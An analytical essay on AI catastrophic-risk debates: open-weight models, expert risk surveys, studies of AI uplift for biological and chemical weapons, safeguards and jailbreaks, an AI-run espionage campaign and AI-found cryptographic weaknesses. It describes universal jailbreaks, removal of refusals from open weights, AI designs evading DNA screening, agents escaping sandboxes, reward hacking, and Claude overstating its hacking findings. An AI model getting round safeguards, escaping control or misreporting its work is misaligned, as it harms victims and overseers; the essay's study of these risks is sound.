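Bengio has promoted open source throughout his career. He welcomes today's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because they help safety research and spread the technology more widely. He would object only once a model could serve as a weapon. Timing is crucial because nobody can recall a released model, and a government that waited for proof of danger might not have it until after an attack.

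Eric Xing, whose university trains and publishes its own models, defended openness as the natural way to do science, because other people can study, understand and improve an open model. He asked whether anyone would feel safer with a single car maker in the world than with 10 or 100. He said that technology is not evil in itself and that closing a model does not stop people from misusing the technology. He also pointed out that a virus design has to pass through laboratories and other physical checkpoints before it can hurt anybody.

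Xing's last argument was that societies adapt. He said people grow used to a powerful invention and learn to judge it better, much as a population exposed to a virus suffers some casualties and comes out stronger. This is a reasonable description of cars, and perhaps of fake videos, but a poor answer to a virus that kills half the population, because adaptation depends on surviving the early mistakes. Harari made a similar point when he asked how to build in a "self-correcting mechanism" so that humanity would have a second chance after a wrong choice. He said it took 200 years of terrible wars to learn how to run an industrial society, even though the technology was only steam engines.

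Yejin Choi supported openness mainly because she wants countries like Korea, where she grew up, to be able to build AI instead of relying on one or two others for everything. Sharing also saves money, because few organisations can afford large data centres, and it helps organisations make small models that suit their own needs. She limited her support to "the time being".

Choi also proposed a different remedy for dangerous knowledge. She would like to build models that understand human norms well enough to refuse to learn harmful material, as most people would. Today's models are "too dumb", she said, because they learn from whatever text developers give them, including text about biological weapons. Her proposal goes further than training a model to refuse requests, because a clever question may still get such a model to reveal harmful material it has learned.

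A model that refuses to learn dangerous material would have to understand a text fairly well to recognise it as dangerous. Much of the relevant biology is also ordinary medical knowledge, so a cautious model might refuse to learn things that doctors need. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter its parameters and training method, and could remove the refusal before teaching it the missing material. Bengio raised another problem on the panel when he asked Choi how she would deal with reward hacking, in which a system scores well in training by doing something its developers did not want. A model might understand human values and still pursue something slightly different. Choi answered that an AI should balance many goals, as people do, and ask humans when the right choice is unclear. Her answer did not include a way to produce that behaviour.

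Bengio proposed having "a few, not just one" of the AI systems that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and decentralising the power to control them. He gave few details, and his aim of keeping such systems from terrorists conflicts with his aim of preventing any one owner from dominating. Each additional owner makes domination by one of them less likely, but adds another place from which someone could steal the model.

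### How much time restrictions would buy

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that AI has no scarce ingredient comparable to enriched uranium, that the methods for building it are widely known, and that training costs keep falling. Concentrating AI in a few systems also means that one flaw can affect everybody, as when computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Bengio's preference for several systems only partly addresses this risk.

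Much depends on how far open-weight models trail the closed ones that companies keep on their own computers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the gap between the frontier and what the public can get was "at most a few months, not years". In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Bengio described a similar gap between countries, saying on the World Economic Forum podcast that all the leading American and Chinese systems reach about the same competence within six to twelve months of one another. These estimates are for general ability, and the delay could be longer or shorter for a particular skill such as designing proteins.

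If the gap stays that small, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January could be available for download by the summer. Guarding the closed model would have delayed the ability's spread by half a year. To delay it longer, governments would have to stop open releases everywhere, including in countries that see open models as their best chance of catching up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such a policy to escalate from restrictions on open models to licences for every release, and perhaps to limits on where researchers may travel. They ask its supporters to say in advance where they would stop.

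Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. Governments would pay for stronger hospital networks, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and early-warning systems. This is good advice on almost any view of AI, although they concede that governments have done little of it so far. Delay would still help, because, as they say, testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A hospital, for example, could use a six-month delay to repair its systems.

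The disagreement about open models is also smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor say open releases would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them "cautiously" and being ready to change course. Bengio likewise supports open models now and expects to oppose them later. But Bengio would restrict a model in anticipation of harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong need a very strong justification.

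### The 40% of researchers

Bengio did not name the poll behind his remark that 40% of machine-learning researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe. It was almost certainly the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023 and first reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace leads research at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also summarises the survey's result as "roughly 40%". The survey was more than two years old when Bengio cited it, though the journal version of the paper had come out only in October 2025.

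In that version, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Bengio's 40% is near the bottom of that range, so he did not exaggerate. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the respondents behind the 38% were judging what would happen if someone developed AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has reason to lower the figure accordingly.

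The other questions asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the team used four versions in all, and that the median (middle) answer was 5% on three and 10% on the other. A minority of very high estimates pulled the mean well above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for one version, based on 1,321 answers. News reports sometimes confused the two measures. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, for example, called the 5% a mean.

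The typical respondent therefore estimated the risk at half the figure Bengio cited. His statement was still accurate, because he attributed this view to 40% of researchers, not to the profession as a whole.

AI Impacts defends the survey against the charge that worried researchers were more likely to finish it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. People who gave up halfway therefore can't have biased the results much, but those who ignored the invitation could still have done so, since they may have cared less about the subject.

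A more basic problem is that the survey had no questions about weapons. Its figures cover every way AI might end or permanently disempower humanity, including a takeover by AI systems with no terrorist involved. They also exclude a biological attack that killed ten million people, which would count as mass destruction but would not threaten the species. The answers are evidence of how worried researchers are about AI overall, but they cannot be used as the probability that Bengio's five premises are true.

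There is little newer evidence. When AlexChalk asked on an online forum in July 2025 for more recent surveys (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), Grace replied that one from 2024 was still to come. The paper on the public event polled attendees of a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, whose mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. Its explanations for the gap include AI's progress since 2023, but also the audience's choice to attend, so the result cannot show that researchers have changed their minds.

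Individual experts differ far more than the averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives Bengio's as 20%, a number he used in 2023. By Davos, he preferred to call himself agnostic.

### What risk is acceptable

Bengio wants to replace the 10% with one in a million. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance would mean 800 million expected deaths (the number killed multiplied by the probability), and one in a million would mean 8,000. The survey's median of 5% would mean 400 million. These are upper limits, because the survey's figure also covers permanent disempowerment, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

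The panel's moderator, Nicholas Thompson, contrasted the 10% with nuclear power, where he said people accept something like a one in 10 million chance that a plant explodes. Bengio's own example was one serious accident in a million years. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10%, because limits for reactors are yearly rates for a single plant, while most of the survey questions had no end date.

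One version of the question did ask about the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean answer of 14.4%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.16% a year, or one chance in 640. A 10% risk over the same period is roughly one in 950 a year. Bengio's reactor, at one in a million a year, would have a 0.01% chance of an accident in a century, so the 10% risk is about a thousand times as high. Comparing 10% directly with one in a million gives a ratio of a hundred thousand, because it sets a risk per century against a risk per year. With some 400 reactors in the world, the chance of an accident at any of them within a century would be about 4% at that rate. No reactor accident could kill 8 billion people, however, so it would be reasonable to demand a much lower probability from AI.

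Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from models of how failures combine. Their estimates can be wrong, but other engineers can check each part. The survey figures, by contrast, are guesses about an event that has never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and repeated it in their longer essay. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They add that the true risk from misaligned AI could be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They regard the danger of biological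 weapons as real, but do not think AI changes the remedy.

Molly Hickman replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful and can help policymakers. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose business depends on that being true, but she has a point. Governments prepare for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its likelihood, and they have to decide how to prepare whether or not they name a number. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because astronomers could wait for better measurements at no risk, while some of the most informative observations of AI might be accidents.

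The estimates on Metaculus are lower than the survey's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The AI risk alone would still mean around 240 million expected deaths. The paper examines how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Bengio rejects that trade when humanity's survival is at stake. The expected deaths alone cannot settle how much risk to accept, because AI that cured diseases would also save lives, and slowing it down would mean saving fewer.

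Bengio's conclusion does not depend much on the 10% figure. Even 0.01%, the ceiling of LeCun's estimate, is a hundred times higher than one in a million and would mean 800,000 expected deaths. Someone who thinks Bengio overstates the danger a thousandfold could still agree that the risk is too high. The figure does affect how much to give up to reduce the risk. A 10% risk might justify halting the development of the most powerful systems, while a 0.01% risk might justify only tests and insurance.

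A government could require developers to bring the risk below Bengio's threshold, but at present nobody could show that they had done it. People who guess at probabilities cannot tell one in ten thousand from one in a million, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their guesses against.

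## How much AI helps to make biological weapons

Bengio told Business Today that the technology behind new medicines could also produce new pathogens. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), his International AI Safety Report emphasised that advances in AI's scientific abilities have increased the threat of new biological weapons. Two kinds of AI could contribute to that threat, each helping an attacker in a different way.

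Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why one went wrong, but a person still has to do the work. Biological design models, which developers train on protein or DNA sequences, generate new sequences rather than advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews both kinds. One of its examples is ESM3, a design model that produced a working fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of its nearest known relative. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how well variants of the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

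Bengio's remark about medicines and his example on the panel of a virus-writing machine apply most directly to design models. Most experiments with human volunteers have tested language models, which far more people use. The two kinds are starting to merge, because a language model can operate other software. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, without human direction, designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs.

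### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources, such as a search engine. A model that only repeats a textbook provides no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. To measure uplift, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both groups internet access but only one of them AI, and set everyone the same task. They can't ask anybody to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar knowledge or skills. How well the results apply to weapons therefore depends on how closely those tasks resemble making one.

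Researchers report the difference between the groups as one of two ratios, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 18% succeed with it. The ratio of the success rates is 18/5, or 3.6. The odds ratio compares the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Here it is (0.18/0.82) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 4.2. The two ratios differ more when success is more common. If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the ratio of the success rates would be only 1.6, but the odds ratio would be 4.

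Early trials found that AI helped little. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Results changed as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Such company trials were very small, often with eight to ten people, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

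### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, and many of its questions include images. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question typically lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

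This strict scoring explains why expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. The best model in 2025 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 58% on an updated version of the test.

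A high score is good evidence that a model knows what tends to go wrong in a virology experiment. It is much weaker evidence that the model could guide a beginner through one, because experts wrote the questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know how to use.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could get at this knowledge. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments were given eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. When they could consult several language models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities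 Test, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, slightly better than the experts, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%.

That is a large effect, although the virology scores come from a small group. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, while the other 47 mostly did one coding task each. On one long virology problem, AI made no clear difference (53.4% with it, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key paper. If they are right, much of AI's help on that kind of task is in finding the right source. The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners using them did, so the beginners were not making full use of them.

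The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set a task closer to planning real work. In a study described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, volunteers without a scientific background wrote a procedure for a virology experiment but did not have to carry it out. The odds that the procedure was feasible were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scored the procedures on a ten-point scale, which it checked by having some AI-written procedures carried out in a laboratory.

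### Tests of laboratory skill

The largest trial in a real laboratory gave a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

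Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. People with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more confident.

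The trial probably rules out a very large effect for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it can't settle whether AI helped them moderately. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

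The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did separate tasks rather than one project from start to finish. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, better models and some training. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten participants. Its result favoured AI, but the difference was far too small to be conclusive.

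AISI says its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This is more worrying than the Boston result, but AISI has not published enough detail to explain why the two differ. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since a person who is doing well may have more reason to keep asking questions.

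The published laboratory trials have mostly tested beginners, who may not be the greatest concern. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and notice a bad answer. They also cite an analysis arguing that practical skill is less of a barrier than many believe, and that current models can accurately guide a user through the production of a known human virus. Participants in Boston also had access to accurate guidance at least some of the time, but most still failed.

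### A virus written by a model

In 2025, researchers used two biological design models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174. When they made the designs in the laboratory, 16 produced working viruses. Chan and colleagues describe the sequences as substantially new.

This result supports part of Bengio's thought experiment, because a model generated the sequence of a working virus that did not exist in nature. But the viruses in the experiment infect bacteria, not people, and a later analysis found that the working designs stay close to known phages. A virus capable of causing a pandemic would also have to multiply in human cells, spread between people and make them ill, and a new sequence does not guarantee any of this. Chan and colleagues found no published case of a new, AI-designed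 human pathogen confirmed by experiment. The phage experiment also relied on specialists to build and test the model's designs, so it did not measure how much AI would help anyone else.

### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

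Much of the evidence comes from experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. They rated its help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights that only a few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible. Reviewers also found errors in scale of a factor of ten or more, guesses presented as figures, and a tendency to dismiss practical obstacles until someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, while others carried them forward.

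In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists and scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is only their opinion, since no team tried it without one. The exercise suggests that a competent biologist can use a model to work well outside their field, which matters more for the higher threshold than what a beginner can do.

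Anthropic has sounded less sure about that threshold over time. In June 2026 it wrote that placing the previous model, Mythos 5, below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic is judging its own product, and finding that a model had crossed the threshold could be expensive for the company. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests, larger trials with people and independent assessments of the risk.

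### Chemical weapons

In an example of dual use from chemistry, researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic compounds and made it search for them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical agents. The list is alarming on its own, but it is far from a weapon, and most of the candidates may be impractical to produce.

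There is less evidence on how much AI advice helps with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Anthropic describes three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1. Two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Three ratings that differ this much are weak evidence about the model. A chemical agent can't spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much of it an attacker can make and deliver. AI that only supplied knowledge would not remove that limit.

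### Materials, laboratories and robots

Eric Xing objected on the Davos panel that advice alone isn't enough to build a weapon. Anyone can look up the idea of a nuclear bomb on Google, he said, but they can't build one, because they would need materials and laboratories, and generations of regulation have put checkpoints in the way. He said AI faces another checkpoint because it is software and has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm. According to the dig.watch transcript, Bengio replied that people can act on the AI's behalf, and that robots eventually will too. Xing answered that humans also have to pass checkpoints.

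The Boston trial supports Xing. Its participants had a laboratory, the right materials somewhere in the stockroom and the best models of the time, but about 19 in 20 failed to finish the core tasks. Xing's nuclear comparison is less convincing. A bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas Chan and colleagues note that the materials and equipment for biological weapons often overlap with those of ordinary research. Pathogens can also reproduce, unlike uranium or plutonium.

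The first half of Bengio's reply adds little in a case of misuse, because a person is already involved and the question is whether that person can do the work. The second half matters more, because a robot could supply the manual skill that beginners lack. Robots have begun to do this on a small scale. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system that uses a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Both systems relied on an existing laboratory, and neither obtained its own supplies. Automation could therefore remove the need for manual skill while leaving some of Xing's checkpoints in place, because whoever owns the robot can still ask what a customer wants it to make.

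A simple calculation shows why the two men's disagreement matters. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An AI that raises the chance for one step to 90% raises the overall chance to 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Even perfect help with that step would only double the original chance. But if the AI raises the chance for every step to 70%, the overall chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, more than five times the original.

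Modest help with every step can thus be more dangerous than excellent help with only one. Going from 50% to 70% is a 1.4-fold improvement, which happens to match the pooled estimate from the Boston trial. But 17% is not a forecast, because the trial's estimate is compatible with no effect, the 50% is invented, and real steps aren't independent, since someone skilled enough to complete one is more likely to complete the next.

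Xing could point out that if regulators hold one step to a 1% chance of success, the total chance can't exceed 1%, however much AI helps with the other four. Bengio could answer that there may be more than one attacker. With ten independent attempts at 3% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%, and at 17% each it is about 84%. Both points are reasons to strengthen the physical controls, and Bengio's is also a reason to keep attackers from getting AI's help.

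### Safeguards and their reliability

Developers of language models rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and intervene when one becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Legitimate scientists therefore sometimes get the weaker model. Anthropic accepts this because misuse could be catastrophic, and it gives vetted life-science organisations a version with looser restrictions.

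In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This figure may exaggerate the safeguards' weakness, because many of the tasks were questions that a student might ask, and participants who didn't mention a problem may not have tested the safeguards very hard. The study also provides little evidence about classifiers of the kind Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The first model with them, Claude Opus 4, became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

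AISI's tests are more informative, because its experts were trying to defeat the safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system they tested. But the effort required has risen. Of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of the earlier one and more than seven hours for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Simple methods that anyone can find still worked on some other recent systems, and if a developer has published a model's weights, a user can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any classifier.

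A classifier also has to be running to block anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. An attacker would not have had to get past the classifiers in those conversations during those eleven months. Anthropic has offered rewards to people who find ways past the classifiers, and it has built an automated system that also looks for them.

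Classifiers that look for bad intentions are much less useful for biological design models, which can't recognize what a user intends and so can't refuse. Their developers have instead tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later trained the model further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. In tests, ESM3 could often reconstruct hazardous proteins that its developers had removed from the data. Filtering may work better for language models. AISI sees early evidence that it can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, but is unsure how precise filtering can be.

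Developers also cannot control who uses a biological AI tool once it is fully open source. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

The last safeguard is screening by the companies that make DNA to order, which doesn't depend on which AI a customer used. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of hazardous sequences. This worked reasonably well when a dangerous sequence had to resemble a known one, but AI design tools can produce proteins that look different and may still keep a harmful function. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that screening software did not reliably catch these proteins. They told the software's makers before publishing, and updates improved detection substantially. Anthropic also tested whether Mythos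 5.1 could design DNA for ten dangerous viruses that would get past screening. The model met all the criteria for only one virus, but the company doubts that scores on this test show whether a design would work in a laboratory.

Chan and colleagues recommend that DNA suppliers check who their customers are and screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Screening practices still vary widely between companies. Some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make DNA, so an outside supplier may never see the order. Screening would have to be built into those machines in a form that their owners can't switch off.

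## Cyberattacks and AI agents that act against instructions

Eric Xing's checkpoints work because somebody has to handle physical material, but a cyberattack needs no laboratory. An AI agent can issue the commands itself, so an agent that knows how to break into a network can often do it. Hacking is therefore relevant to both parts of Bengio's warning. A person can order an agent to break into a company, and an agent given a harmless task may break into one because that looks like a way to complete the task.

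### Misuse and loss of control

The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to tell misuse from a loss of control, since the stolen files would look the same. The two differ in where the harmful aim came from. In misuse, an AI carries out a person's harmful aim, so a developer can respond by vetting customers, training the model to refuse and watching for suspicious requests. In a loss of control, the users may all be honest, so vetting them doesn't help, and the developer has to change or contain the system itself.

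Loss of control also requires that the operators cannot reliably stop or correct the system. If an agent ignores an instruction but stops when someone presses a button, its operators are still in control. Hacking ability directly threatens that control. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with little or no connection to the outside, but a sandbox is software that a good enough hacker can break. In 2026, agents did get out of their sandboxes, though not into the physical world.

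### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The best-documented case of misuse came a few months before Bengio's interview. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The attackers sought information, and Anthropic reports no physical damage.

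Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of human attention. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

That calculation makes the attackers look more capable than they were. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. They also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and the AI saved them labour rather than giving them a new kind of attack.

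Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, and its report has no technical data that outsiders could use to confirm the attribution. Even so, the case supports two of Bengio's premises. A hostile group got access to a leading closed model, and its training to refuse harmful work did not stop the group from launching its campaign.

Warnings had grown more urgent by August 2026, when more than 100 companies signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell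 security products and benefit from alarm, but OpenAI was probably not trying to attract customers by restricting part of its own product.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves that a message or website is genuine. AI models had already found many programming errors in cryptographic software, which engineers can fix with an update. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported flaws in the mathematics itself.

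HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures, was designed to survive attack by future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years before the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

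The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The version that Claude attacked scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. Claude made the best attack of its kind on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

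Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took almost a month to satisfy themselves that it was right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, explains why the AES attack was harder to verify than the complete attack on HAWK. Anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers keys, but a speed-up that nobody could ever run in full needs a proof. Even when a computer checks the proof, an expert has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

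On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Three days earlier, the American agencies responsible for cyber policy (ONCD), codebreaking (NSA) and infrastructure defence (CISA) had judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

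The severity of the weaknesses is hard to judge because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Two days before the joint statement, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement confirmed a mathematical weakness but not a practical attack. Bengio recommended similar secrecy for the biologist who knows a deadly sequence, but in both cases a rival laboratory may make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI concede this, and plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

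The companies made these discoveries to warn defenders, which was not misuse, and the timing was fairly lucky. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. He made an exception for AI undermining all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. The new standards have held so far, but anyone who stores encrypted traffic now could read it later if a practical attack on the old algorithms appears.

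### Destruction or disruption

Paoletto points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography also protects electricity grids, so attacks on it could have consequences well beyond stolen emails. But the record so far suggests that it would be difficult to kill as many people with a cyberattack as with a nuclear or biological weapon.

In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 the WannaCry software locked computers across British hospitals, which cancelled thousands of appointments, but a later analysis of hospital records found no significant change in deaths. After a 2024 attack on a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. Cyberattacks can kill, but these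 attacks caused far fewer deaths than the bombing of Hiroshima.

This record may be a poor guide to attacks run by AI. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to another hospital, and a utility can borrow engineers from its neighbours, but neither works if those neighbours are under attack too. A shortage of skilled people has limited how many targets an attacker can handle, and the 2025 campaign suggests that AI agents loosen that limit. The damage would also have to last more than a few days, because most services can run by hand for that long.

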